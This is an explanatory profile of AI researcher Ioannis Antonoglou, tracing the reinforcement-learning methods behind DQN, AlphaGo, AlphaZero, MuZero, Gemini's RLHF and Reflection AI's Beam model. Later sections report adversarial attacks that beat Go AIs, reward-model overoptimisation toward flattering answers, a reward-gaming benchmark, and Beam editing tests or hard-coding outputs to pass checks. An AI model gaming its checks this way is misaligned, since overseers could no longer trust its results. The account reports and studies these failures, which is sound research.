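# Ioannis Antonoglou: research at DeepMind and role at Reflection AI

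## Who is Ioannis Antonoglou, and what was his part in deep Q-networks and AlphaGo?

Ioannis Antonoglou is a Greek artificial intelligence researcher who worked at DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, and then co-founded Reflection AI, where he is chief technology officer. His field is reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a system by trial and error, using rewards for the results of its actions. He co-authored the papers on the deep Q-network (DQN), a program that learned Atari video games from screen pixels, and on AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional at the board game Go on a full-sized board without a handicap.

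Antonoglou told the AI newsletter Turing Post in 2026 that he joined DeepMind in 2012, when it had about 20 to 25 people. *From AlphaGo to Autonomous Agents*, a profile by Endeavor Greece, which supports entrepreneurs, says he arrived late that year as employee number 25 and the sixth member of the research team. The DQN papers came out in 2013 and 2015, and AlphaGo played its two famous matches in October 2015 and March 2016. He then worked on AlphaZero and MuZero, two successors of AlphaGo, and says he led the training of Google's Gemini models on human feedback before he left. In 2024 he founded Reflection AI with Misha Laskin, another DeepMind researcher. It is unclear where he studied, because the profile and Endeavor Greece's podcast page, *Ioannis Antonoglou, Reflection AI* (2025), name different Greek universities.

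### Reward, policy and value

A simple game illustrates the terms reward, policy and value function. A player stands in a room with two doors. The left door gives 1 point and ends the game. The right door gives no points but leads to a second room, where a button gives 10 points. The points are the reward. The policy is the rule the player uses to choose the next action, such as "always go left" or "go left three times in four". The value function estimates how much future reward to expect from a given situation.

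Researchers usually give later rewards less weight, multiplying them by a discount factor γ for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, the right door is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the left door is worth 1. A player who looks only at the immediate reward chooses the left door, even though it is worth less.

### Deep Q-networks

DQN learns a number, Q(s,a), for each action a in each situation s. This number is the discounted reward to expect after taking that action and playing as well as possible from then on. Once these numbers are right, the policy is simply to take the action with the highest Q.

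To learn them, the program compares its estimate with what happens one step later. Suppose it takes action a in situation s, receives reward r and lands in situation s′. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train the network towards the target

r + γ max Q(s′,a′)

where the maximum runs over every action a′ available in s′. Training shrinks the squared difference between this target and the current Q(s,a). In the toy game, let the network put the right door at 4 and the button at 10. The player goes right, and the target is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The estimate was 5 too low, so training adjusts the network's weights to bring it closer to 9. Repeated over many games, such updates carry news of a reward backwards, one step at a time, to the actions that made it possible. That matters in Atari, where thousands of steps can separate an action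 from its result.

The learning rule, Q-learning, was decades old, but earlier researchers had shown that combining it with a neural network could make the estimates diverge instead of settling. The usual training methods assume independent examples, whereas consecutive screens of a game look almost alike. The player's current policy also determines what data the network sees next. If moving left currently looks like the best action, the training data will come mostly from the left of the screen, and a small change in the estimates can shift the data to the right.

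Mnih and colleagues addressed this with experience replay, a technique from the early 1990s. The program stores every transition (situation, action, reward, next situation) in a memory that holds the most recent million, and each update trains the network on 32 of them drawn at random. Random sampling breaks up runs of similar screens. It also mixes data from many past versions of the policy, which dampens the feedback between the network's estimates and the data it trains on. Each transition can also be used in several updates. Another problem was that the training target depends on the same network that is learning to match it. The 2013 formulation computes the target with fixed parameters from the previous iteration, while later versions use a separate copy of the network that is updated periodically. These methods had no mathematical guarantee of convergence, but Mnih and colleagues saw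 no divergence in any of their experiments.

The network received the last four frames, in grey and shrunk to 84 × 84 pixels, and produced one Q for each joystick action. At the start of training, the program chose all its actions at random. The random share fell to a tenth over the first million frames, so the program kept trying actions that its estimates did not favour. All positive rewards counted as 1 and all negative ones as −1, which let the same training settings work across games but hid the difference between small and large rewards. The settings were the same for every game except Space Invaders, where the program acted on every third frame instead of every fourth because the blinking lasers were invisible at every fourth frame.

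| Game | Best earlier learner on engineered features | DQN, average | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Breakout | 6 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 159 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −17 | 20 | −3 |
| Q*bert | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 271 | 581 | 3,690 |

DQN beat the human expert on three of the seven games. The human scores are medians after about two hours of play on each game, so the "expert" was not necessarily a record holder. Mnih and colleagues describe DQN's performance on Beam Rider as close to human, which is generous because DQN scored 4,092 and the human scored 7,456. They say DQN did much worse than the human on Q*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders because these games require long-term strategy.

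The 2015 *Nature* paper extended the method to 49 games. In *From Pixels to Actions*, DeepMind's own summary, Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) report that DQN beat earlier machine learning methods on 43 of them and passed 75% of a professional tester's level on more than half. In Breakout, it learned to dig a tunnel at one end of the wall so the ball bounced behind the bricks. They also report that performance dropped severely when replay was switched off, which is the best evidence that replay helped as claimed.

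Antonoglou told Turing Post that DQN was "the first deep RL agent to exist". The 2013 paper claims only that it was the first deep learning model to learn control directly from high-dimensional sensory input by RL. It also acknowledges TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that had reached superhuman play some twenty years earlier with a small neural network, and a system that handled simple visual control tasks after a separate network had compressed the images. DQN's advance was to use a single network from pixels to actions, on many games, with hardly any tailoring. A few Atari games stayed difficult for years. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on RL and games, dates success across 57 Atari games to 2020.

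### Choosing which memories to replay

The 2013 paper acknowledged that its replay method had a weakness, because random sampling gives every memory equal importance. Antonoglou and three colleagues worked on a remedy in *Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015). They illustrate the problem with an artificial task in which the player must choose the right action n times in a row to earn any reward, and one wrong action ends the attempt. Random play succeeds with probability 1 in 2ⁿ, so for n = 10 the memory holds about a thousand failures for each success, and uniform sampling draws almost only failures.

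Their method favours transitions with a large gap δ between the network's estimate and its target (the 5 in the toy game). A transition with priority p, roughly the size of δ, is drawn with probability proportional to p^α. At α = 0 the draw is uniform. At α = 0.6, which they used in one variant, an error a hundred times larger makes replay about 16 times as likely. They had tried always replaying the transition with the largest error, but that concentrates on a few noisy transitions and neglects the rest. Favouring some transitions also skews the averages that the network is learning, so updates from over-sampled transitions are given less weight, and this correction reaches full strength by the end of training.

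With this change DQN improved on 41 of 49 games, and its median score rose from 48% to 106% of the human level, on a scale where random play is 0%. The 48% is the score, on a stricter test, of the original DQN from the *Nature* paper with "human-level control" in its title. Schaul and colleagues started each test game from a position taken from human play, which stops an agent from relying on a memorised opening, and the original DQN then beat the human on only 15 of 49 games. The change raised the median of Double DQN, a stronger baseline that corrects a tendency to overestimate Q, by less, from 111% to 128%, though learning was about twice as fast.

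### How AlphaGo chooses a move

DQN reacts to the current screen and never looks ahead. Go requires looking ahead, but it has far too many possible continuations for a program to check them all. A chess program can start scoring a position by counting pieces, but Go has no easy way to score one. In Sequoia Capital's *ReflectionAI founder Ioannis Antonoglou*, a podcast interview by one of Reflection's investors, Antonoglou explained that a Go professional asked why one position is better than another will say it feels better. AlphaGo used two neural networks to approximate this intuition. Given a position, the policy network assigns each move a probability, and the value network estimates the chance of winning.

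By his account, the team first trained the policy network on a large set of human games to predict the move the human had played. The network then played against itself, and the team improved it by policy gradient, a form of RL that raises the probability of the winning side's moves and lowers the probability of the losing side's. This also rewards blunders in won games, but over enough games the good moves turn up more often among the wins. Finally, the improved policy played itself again to produce a large collection of positions, each with a known winner, and the value network learned to predict that winner. The value network therefore estimates which side would win on average if both kept playing like this policy, and the estimate can be wrong against an opponent who plays differently.

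Monte Carlo tree search joins the networks together. It is a way to plan by exploring promising sequences of future moves and averaging how well they turn out, and Go programs had relied on it since 2006. From the current position, AlphaGo runs many simulated lines of play. At every position s along a line it follows the move a with the largest

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Here Q(s,a) is the average result so far of simulations that passed through that move. It plays a similar role to DQN's Q but comes from search. P(s,a) is the policy network's probability for the move, N(s,a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N(s) is the total for all moves from that position, and c sets how much the search explores.

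In a made-up example, c = 1 and results run from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win. After 100 simulations from a position, the search has tried move A 79 times and move B 19 times. A has an average result of 0.55 and a policy probability of 0.40. B looks worse on both measures, at 0.52 and 0.20.

- A scores 0.55 + 0.40 × 10/80 = 0.60.
- B scores 0.52 + 0.20 × 10/20 = 0.62.

The next simulation explores B because the search has visited it much less. If that simulation ends in a position worth only 0.12, B's average falls to 0.50 and its score to about 0.596. A's score stays at about 0.600, so the following simulation returns to A. The search can therefore still explore a move that the policy network rates poorly if its results stay good, and it soon stops using time on a bad one.

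When a simulation reaches a new position, AlphaGo scores it by combining the value network's estimate with the result of a quick game played out to the end. It then uses that score to update the averages for the moves that led there. When time is up, it plays the move it has tried most often. Antonoglou describes the search as minimax, in which each side picks its best move knowing that the other will do the same. The tree search actually averages scores, but because it keeps returning to the strongest replies for both sides, the averages move towards the minimax answer. Gelly and Silver, writing about Go programs before AlphaGo, note that such a search converges on the optimal tree if memory and computation are unlimited.

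How much of AlphaGo's strength to credit to RL depends partly on where the match program got its probabilities P. They came from the network that imitated humans, not the one improved by self-play, because the human-like network gave weight to more moves and worked better inside the search. The self-play policy mainly served to generate the games that trained the value network.

### Fan Hui and Lee Sedol

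Before AlphaGo, top professionals could give the best programs a three-stone head start and still win, according to *AlphaGo*, a set of University of Alberta course notes. In October 2015, AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional, 5–0 in formal games and 3–2 in blitz games. Anders Kierulf, who develops Go software, had expected such a win to be at least five years away. In *Google's AlphaGo Beats Professional Go Player*, Kierulf (2016) wrote that he had been right to think tree search was essential, but wrong to think a program would need more methods specific to Go.

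AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean player ranked 9 dan, the highest rank, 4–1 in March 2016. Lee's only win came in the fourth game, according to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo*. Antonoglou says the team went into the match with "cautious optimism". AlphaGo ranked far above other programs on their internal leaderboard, but he thought only the best human players could find its blind spots.

Move 37 of the second game looked at first like one of those blind spots, and Antonoglou recalls that the team thought AlphaGo had made an error. According to Manning's *AlphaGo*, a chapter in a programming book, the commentator Michael Redmond, a professional player, briefly took the stone off his demonstration board and looked around as if to check that he had the right move. The move turned out to be excellent, and Antonoglou cites it as proof that the system was creative. But it can be explained more modestly,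 since the search can choose a move that the policy network rates as unlikely when the search results favour it.

In the fourth game, AlphaGo failed to predict Lee's move 78. It evaluated the move as a mistake, estimated that it was winning and did not answer properly. The selection formula suggests how this could happen, though Antonoglou does not discuss it. A reply with a very small P gets few simulations, and if the value network also misjudges the positions that follow, nothing leads the search to explore that reply further. After the match, the team assembled a benchmark of such errors and tried several remedies. Antonoglou says a larger network of a different design and more self-play worked best, and this work led to AlphaZero.

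The interview transcript contains one error about hardware. It quotes Antonoglou as saying that early versions of AlphaGo ran on 1,200 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors (GPUs), and that the version that faced Lee used "48 GPUs". That should be 48 TPUs, the chips that Google designs for neural networks. He then describes primitive, first-generation custom accelerators, which fits Google's chips, and one of the hosts recalls him saying that Google had wanted a test customer for its TPUs. DeepMind's 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero also gives 48 TPUs for the version that beat Lee. An account of the match hosted by O'Reilly repeats *The Economist*'s figure of 1,920 processors and 280 GPUs, but DeepMind's own number is more reliable.

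### Credit on the early papers

Antonoglou is fifth of seven authors on the 2013 DQN paper, fourteenth of nineteen on its 2015 successor in *Nature*, and third of four on the prioritized replay paper. He is eighth of twenty on the AlphaGo paper, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016). In machine learning, the first authors listed usually did most of the hands-on work and the last ones supervised it, so these positions suggest that he made a real contribution but did not lead the projects. They don't show which component he built. The 2013 paper has no statement of who did what, but *Nature* asks authors for one, and those statements are better evidence for the 2015 and 2016 papers than the order of names. He was later first author of a 2022 paper on planning under chance, according to ML Anthology's publication list *Antonoglou,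 Ioannis*.

Company and event biographies make stronger claims about his role. SXSW London's speaker page, *Ioannis Antonoglou*, calls him "a founding engineer at Google DeepMind" and "a core architect" of AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero. His early arrival supports the first phrase if it means one of DeepMind's first engineers, which is how he uses it. It does not make him a founder, because Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, whom he names as founders, were already running the company when they recruited him.

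Calling him a "core architect" also implies that he shaped the design, which an author list can't confirm or refute. His own account of AlphaGo is more restrained than the biography. He uses "we", names Aja Huang, the paper's second author, as one of the lead developers, and describes a deeply collaborative engineering effort with many people working on different parts.

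## What did AlphaZero, MuZero and Gemini add to his work?

AlphaGo needed human games to start learning and the rules of Go to plan ahead. AlphaZero learned without human games, and MuZero could also plan without being given the rules. Antonoglou then moved to Gemini, where no fixed set of rules determines whether an answer is good.

### How AlphaZero learns from its own search

AlphaZero starts with random weights, so its first games are close to nonsense. A single network does the two jobs that AlphaGo split between two. Given a position, it outputs a probability p for each move and an estimate v of the result. Before each move the program runs a tree search like AlphaGo's, and the share of simulations that went to each move becomes a second set of probabilities, π. Because the search has looked ahead, π is usually a better guide than p. The program plays both sides from π until the game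 ends with a result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

where the sum runs over the legal moves a. The first term shrinks as v gets closer to the actual result, and the second as p gets closer to π. The last term, scaled by a constant c, keeps the weights small.

Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the search spends 20%, 70% and 10% of its simulations on them. The second term is then 1.14. It would reach its minimum, 0.80, if the network gave the moves probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. Training pushes the network toward those probabilities, so the next search starts from a better first guess.

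Antonoglou told Sequoia Capital that this makes search a "policy improvement operator", a procedure that takes a policy and returns a better one. The network learns to imitate the better policy, and the cycle repeats. He thinks the same method applies to language models, with planning or extra computation in place of the Go search. But a round may not improve the policy. If v is badly wrong about some type of position, the search passes the error on to π, and only games that reach such positions can correct it.

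In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game, with almost identical settings. Each copy then played 100 games at one minute per move.

| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi (Japanese chess) | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
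| Go | AlphaGo Zero, trained for three days | 60 | – | 40 |

AlphaZero passed Stockfish's level after four hours of training, largely because 5,000 TPUs were generating its games. During play it examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, against Stockfish's 70 million, so its network must have been far better at choosing which positions to examine. Chess programmers objected that Stockfish had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions. For the 2018 version of the paper, in *Science*, the team gave Stockfish better conditions and played 1,000 games, of which AlphaZero won 155 and lost six.

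*Learning to Play* calls AlphaZero the first program to be both general and strong. Antonoglou is the fourth of thirteen authors on the 2017 AlphaZero paper, but not one of the three it marks as equal main contributors.

### Did AlphaZero remove AlphaGo's blind spots?

Antonoglou told Sequoia that AlphaZero "solved all the issues that AlphaGo had" with hallucinations, blind spots and robustness. His evidence was that the errors in his team's benchmark had disappeared and that a late version of AlphaGo had won all 60 of its online games against people. These results show that such programs rarely go wrong in ordinary strong play, but not how they fare against an opponent that looks for their weaknesses. Later in the interview, he acknowledged that these networks can have blind spots and suffer adversarial attacks.

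In *Approximate Exploitability* (2020), Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, a DeepMind team that included three AlphaZero co-authors, retrained an AlphaZero from scratch, froze it, and used RL and search to find a strategy that beats it. In chess, the attacker could beat an early checkpoint but not later ones, perhaps because it never won a game against them to learn from. In Go, the team found an exploit that was highly effective no matter how much AlphaZero searched. The attacker steered the game to a nearly full board, where AlphaZero passed with complete confidence and lost under the computer scoring rule. Human players would have removed the dead stones and given AlphaZero the win, so this attack is weak evidence about how well it understands Go.

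*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that is harder to dismiss. Its target was KataGo, the strongest public Go program, which trains by AlphaZero's method with some additions. The attacker trained by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query its network but not see its weights. The first strategy it learned also relied on the scoring rule. After the researchers blocked that, a second attacker learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capture the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, sometimes until one move before the capture.

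This attacker loses to human amateurs, so it does not win by being better at Go. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from its games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer help. The attacker won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, neither of which it had trained against, but people have since used the trick to beat both.

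KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested that defence and two others. One alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board by combining small patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The first three rows of the table come from Wang and colleagues and the rest from Tseng and colleagues. A visit is roughly one simulation in the search, and the December 2023 network plays at a superhuman level with about 64 visits or more.

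| Defender | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo 2022, no defence | Ring | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo May 2023, trained on ring positions | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo December 2023, more such training | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo December 2023, more such training | New trick, not a ring | 512 | 91% |
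| KataGo May 2024, more such training | Retrained ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | New ring | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks take more computation, and more search often helped. The 65% attack won only 27% of games at 65,536 visits, according to the team's summary, *Beyond the Board*, and the 81% attack won only 4% at 4,096. Each defence also worked well against the attacks it had trained on. But a freshly trained attacker beat every defender, usually with a fraction of the computation used to train that defender. Since the transformer failed too, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the problem. A program that only plays equally strong opponents may never need to judge these rings correctly.

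Newer work has not settled the matter. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined convolutional and transformer layers and cut the attack's success rate from 70% to 24%. But they measured this on 24 recorded games and did not train a new attacker against their network, which had learned from human games instead of self-play. The KataGo project moved its main training run to transformers in August and September 2026. In its announcements, the project describes them as stronger and more efficient but reports no results against ring attacks.

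So Antonoglou's claim is plausible for the errors his team had collected, but too strong for robustness in general. The tests leave one uncertainty in his favour, because they all used retrained or related programs and nobody has published such an attack on the original AlphaZero.

### MuZero plans without being given the rules

AlphaZero's search needs a perfect simulator to compute the exact position that follows each move. This is easy in chess and impossible for most problems outside games. MuZero learns its own simulator. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) lists Antonoglou as one of four equal contributors, so his part in MuZero is better documented than his part in any earlier system. The listing fits his description as a co-lead.

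MuZero has three learned functions:

- The representation function h turns what the program has observed so far, such as the last few Atari screens, into a hidden state s, which is a list of numbers.
- The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward r and the next hidden state.
- The prediction function f takes a hidden state and outputs move probabilities p and a value v, as AlphaZero's network does for a real position.

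The two-door game from the previous section shows how the three functions work together. The rewards are still 1 on the left and 10 for the button behind the right door, and the discount factor is still 0.9. First, h encodes the room. The search then uses g and f to evaluate each door. For the left door, g predicts a reward of 1 and f predicts no further reward, for a total of 1. For the right door, g predicts no reward and a new hidden state, and f gives that state a value of 8. The right door is therefore worth 0 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 for now.

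The next simulation goes through the right door again and one step further. From the new hidden state, g predicts a reward of 9.5 for pressing the button and f predicts no reward after that, so this line is worth 0.9 × 9.5 = 8.55. The right door's average rises to about 7.9. The true value is 9, so the learned model is slightly off, but it is accurate enough for the search to choose the right door before the player has touched either one.

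Training replays stretches of real experience. The model starts from a real observation, runs forward five steps using the actions that the program actually took, and compares its predictions with what happened:

l = Σ [ℓʳ(u, r) + ℓᵛ(z, v) + ℓᵖ(π, p)] + c‖θ‖²

The sum covers the starting point and the five steps. The ℓ terms measure the errors between the observed reward u and the prediction r, between the later return z and the value v, and between the search's probabilities π and the network's probabilities p. In board games, z is the final result. In Atari, it is the discounted reward over the next several steps plus the search's estimate of the rewards after that.

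This loss doesn't require the hidden state to look like the real screen. Earlier learned models often had to predict every pixel, which used much of their capacity on scenery that doesn't affect the score. MuZero predicts only reward, value and policy because its search uses nothing else. Antonoglou presents this as a practical choice for the small networks of the time and says a team could also train a general world model separately and add the search afterwards.

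MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, with a smaller network. It was not given the rules in advance, although it was given the legal moves in the current position. On the 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041% of the human level. R2D2, the best earlier system, does not plan and had a median of 1,921%. MuZero beat it on 42 of the games. A version of MuZero that reused past experience more reached a median of 731% with a hundredth of the data. Despite its high median, MuZero scored zero on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are rare.

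Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested how much planning helped. In Go, MuZero kept improving when it searched for up to ten seconds a move, about a hundred times longer than in training. In Atari, the gains were smaller and stopped at around 100 simulations, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate there. When they replaced the training targets with Q-learning, the rule behind DQN, and removed the search on *Ms. Pac-Man*, the program learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. This is direct evidence for Antonoglou's view that search produces better training targets, although it comes from one game.

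### Chance, and uses outside games

The original MuZero models each action in a given state as having one fixed outcome. Suppose instead that a coin is tossed after the player's move. If it lands heads, reply A is worth 10 and reply B is worth 0, and if it lands tails, the values are swapped. A model that predicts a single blended future would assign each reply a value of about 5, but the position is worth 10 because the player sees the coin before replying.

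Antonoglou was first author of *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (ICLR 2022), which extended MuZero to environments with chance events. The new method, Stochastic MuZero, predicts each step in two stages. It first predicts the situation after the player's action but before the chance event. It then predicts the probability of each possible event and the state that follows it. The search branches over these events as well as over actions. Stochastic MuZero matched or beat the best earlier results in backgammon and the number puzzle *2048*, and it played Go as well as the original MuZero.

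The best-measured use of MuZero outside games is video compression. *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression* (Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues, 2022) used MuZero to decide how strongly to compress each frame, aiming for the best picture quality within a target size. MuZero was rewarded for beating its own past average on the same video, first on keeping to the size limit and then on quality. On 3,062 five-second clips, files were on average 6.28% smaller than with the standard method at equal quality. Antonoglou is not an author of that paper.

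Antonoglou told Sequoia that YouTube has used MuZero for compression and that a version of Tesla's self-driving system incorporated it. He cited Tesla's AI Day presentation for the second claim but didn't explain what the system used from MuZero.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The compression team could calculate both size and quality. But there is no formula for how helpful an answer is, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns the reward from people's choices. RLHF has three steps.

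First, people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Second, developers train a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score r. A common version assumes that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

and adjusts the scores to make the choices that people actually made as likely as possible. If A scores 2 points more than B, the model expects people to choose A about 88% of the time. Third, developers use RL to train the language model, now the policy π, to maximise the average over prompts x and its own answers y of

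r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here π₀ is the model before this step, and β sets the penalty for moving away from it. Suppose π₀ gave a certain answer once in 1,000 attempts and π gives it once in 10. The logarithm of the ratio between them is 4.6, so with β = 0.2 the answer loses 0.92 points. The policy will shift that far only if the reward model's score for the answer makes up for the loss.

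Antonoglou points out that this step has roots in game research. For ChatGPT, OpenAI did this step with an algorithm called PPO, which researchers had developed on Atari games and simulated robots.

### Did he lead this work for Gemini?

Antonoglou told Turing Post that he "was leading RLHF for Gemini". The contributor list in Google's technical report, *Gemini* (Anil, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2023), provides independent evidence of his role. It lists him as "Co-Lead, RL Techniques", together with Julian Schrittwieser. David Silver was co-lead for fine-tuning, so three of MuZero's four equal contributors had senior roles in this part of Gemini.

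Antonoglou's title indicates a leading role in RL, but he shared the title, and it does not mention RLHF. Amelia Glaese was lead for human data, which would normally include the comparisons in the first step, and Melvin Johnson led instruction tuning. Press reports say that Misha Laskin, later Antonoglou's co-founder, led reward modelling, the second step. Antonoglou probably jointly led the third step, the RL itself, and uses "RLHF" loosely to mean that step. No public document shows which methods he designed for Gemini or how much they improved it.

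### Exact results and learned rewards

When AlphaZero loses a game, the result z is −1, however convincing its moves looked. A reward model only estimates what people would prefer, and training pushes the language model towards answers with high estimates. If 100 answers are equally good and their scores differ only because of the reward model's errors, a policy that maximises the score will favour the answer that the reward model overrates most. In practice, the overrated answers can be long, confident or flattering. The drift penalty limits the problem without correcting the errors, and new human comparisons can correct only the errors that people notice. AlphaZero could keep improving for as long as its team supplied computation, whereas more optimisation against a fixed reward model can eventually make a language model worse.

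Even exact rewards can measure something slightly different from what people want. The attacker that Timbers and colleagues trained won under the computer's scoring rule, but human players would have scored those games as losses. *CheatBench* (2026), a benchmark for reward gaming, includes a more recent example, in which an AI agent has to win a chess or Go game from a favourable position against Stockfish or KataGo, which the task presents as another model's agent. The task is meant to measure how well the agent plays, but the agent can open files and make API requests, and the instructions do not explicitly forbid help from a chess or Go engine. An agent could therefore win with an engine's moves without showing that it can play.

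## How did this background shape Reflection AI's technical plan, and how has the plan fared?

Antonoglou and Laskin founded Reflection on the argument that RL could provide a new supply of training data. Language models learn mainly from text that people have written, and the amount of good text is limited. With RL, a model can attempt a task, learn from a check of the result and try again, so more computing power produces more training data, as it did for AlphaZero. The founders also argued that agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, need the reliability that game-playing systems had. Small error rates compound over long tasks. An agent that gets 95% of its steps right and can't recover from a mistake will finish a 100-step task about once in 170 attempts. At 99.9%, it will finish about nine times in ten.

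Antonoglou told Turing Post that the company pitched investors two bets, on RL and on open models, and that they believed in it partly because its team were RL experts. Reflection AI still says it has a "conviction that reinforcement learning at scale will unlock the next frontier of capability".

Coding was the obvious place to start because a computer can run a program and check whether it passes its tests. Few other kinds of useful work have a reward almost as clear as the result of a Go game. With an essay, for example, a reward model can only estimate whether people will like it. When the investment firm Lightspeed co-led Reflection's Series A in March 2025, it described the company's aim as solving "autonomous coding" on the way to superintelligence.

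### From Asimov to a model of its own

Reflection's first product, in 2025, was Asimov, an agent that helps engineers understand a company's code. Antonoglou's reasoning, which he repeated to Turing Post in 2026, is that coding agents are held back by not having the context that a company's own engineers have. But Asimov used other firms' models (the forecasting company FutureSearch calls it "third-party-powered"), so it was not much of a test of the founders' argument about RL.

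Running RL at the frontier requires a strong base model, and Reflection had expected to find one. Antonoglou says the weakness of Llama 4, Meta's 2025 open-weight model, showed that no Western lab was supplying one, so Reflection decided to do its own pre-training. He acknowledges in the same interview that Chinese labs had released many frontier open models. Reflection could have run its RL experiments on one of those, but it could not then have offered customers a Western model. His technical reason for pre-training in-house is that the lab can then choose the data with the later RL in mind. At the same time, Reflection widened its goal from a coding agent to a general agent that also uses other tools.

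This made the plan much more expensive. Reflection raised more than $2 billion in October 2025. In 2026 it raised more at a $25 billion valuation and reportedly agreed to rent Nvidia hardware from SpaceX for $6.3 billion, according to *Reflection AI debuts open-source Beam model with 501B parameters* (Deutscher, 2026). In October 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Nvidia, already an investor, was in talks to put in more money or buy the company. It is unclear whether a deal will follow.

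It also made the plan slow. Turing Post's interviewer, Ksenia Se, ended up more sceptical than she had expected, because Reflection had $2 billion and few results, and had chosen "the slowest path in the game". Reflection missed its first target for a flagship model, early 2026. In August, FutureSearch's median forecast for the release was late January 2027, but Reflection unveiled the model, Beam, on 5 October 2026 and released the weights on 16 October.

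### How Reflection built Beam

Beam has 501 billion parameters but uses only about 23 billion of them to process each token, which is a word or piece of a word. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, and a router picks eight of them for each token. Beam therefore needs far less computation per token than a conventional model of the same size.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives some support to the claim that good human data is running short. Pre-training used 23.8 trillion tokens, but only 13.7 trillion of them were unique. Training passed through the code about 2.3 times and the science and technical material about 2.1 times. Reflection was short of material worth training on, not of raw web text, since it had far more of that than it used.

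Pre-training used 6,144 GPUs for 22 days. The main RL run used about 10,500 GPUs for four weeks, or roughly twice as many GPU-days, which shows how heavily the company backed its founding bet. The run produced more than 100 million rollouts, or complete attempts at a task. Reflection believes it is one of the largest RL runs by any open lab.

Reflection AI says it trained Beam with practically no cluster downtime (Deutscher, 2026, *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*). According to the technical report, however, only 77% of the elapsed time in pre-training went into steps that counted towards the final model, and failures interrupted the job 103 times.

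### What the model learns from

The learning method is a variant of GRPO, which the Chinese lab DeepSeek published in 2024. The model attempts the same task several times, and training makes above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely. For example, if success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, and two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. The original method also divides these values by the spread of the rewards. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing.

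AlphaZero learns much more from each game than GRPO does from each attempt, because AlphaZero's search produces a separate target for every move. GRPO gives a whole attempt one score, which applies to good and bad steps alike. In Beam's run, the median attempt took 12 minutes, and about 2% took more than an hour. Antonoglou told Turing Post that the most important question in RL is how to work out which of the many steps deserve the credit.

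Self-play also gave AlphaZero an opponent of its own strength at every stage. Reflection had to adjust the difficulty of its tasks by hand. It collected several million tasks from open collections, vendors and its own generators, and kept nearly one million. It removed tasks that were broken, too easy or too hard, and added a more difficult set of software tasks 83% of the way through the run. On average, then, the model made about 100 attempts per task. These attempts are new data produced by computing power, as the founders had argued. But the rules of Go define both the task and how to score it, while most of Reflection's tasks trace back to things people wrote, such as code repositories, forum questions and scientific papers, and each needs its own way of checking the answer.

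Code gives a checkable reward, as the founders said, but the checks were a constant source of trouble. For software tasks, Reflection took real changes from code repositories and required the tests to fail before the change and pass after it. A model can still pass by editing the tests or hard-coding the expected output, so Reflection ran the tests in a separate environment and had a judge model inspect the solutions that passed. If the judge found cheating, the attempt lost its reward for success. Reflection also built an agent to cheat on terminal tasks and deleted every task that it managed to cheat on. Even so, the team had to keep updating the judge's instructions as Beam found new ways to cheat.

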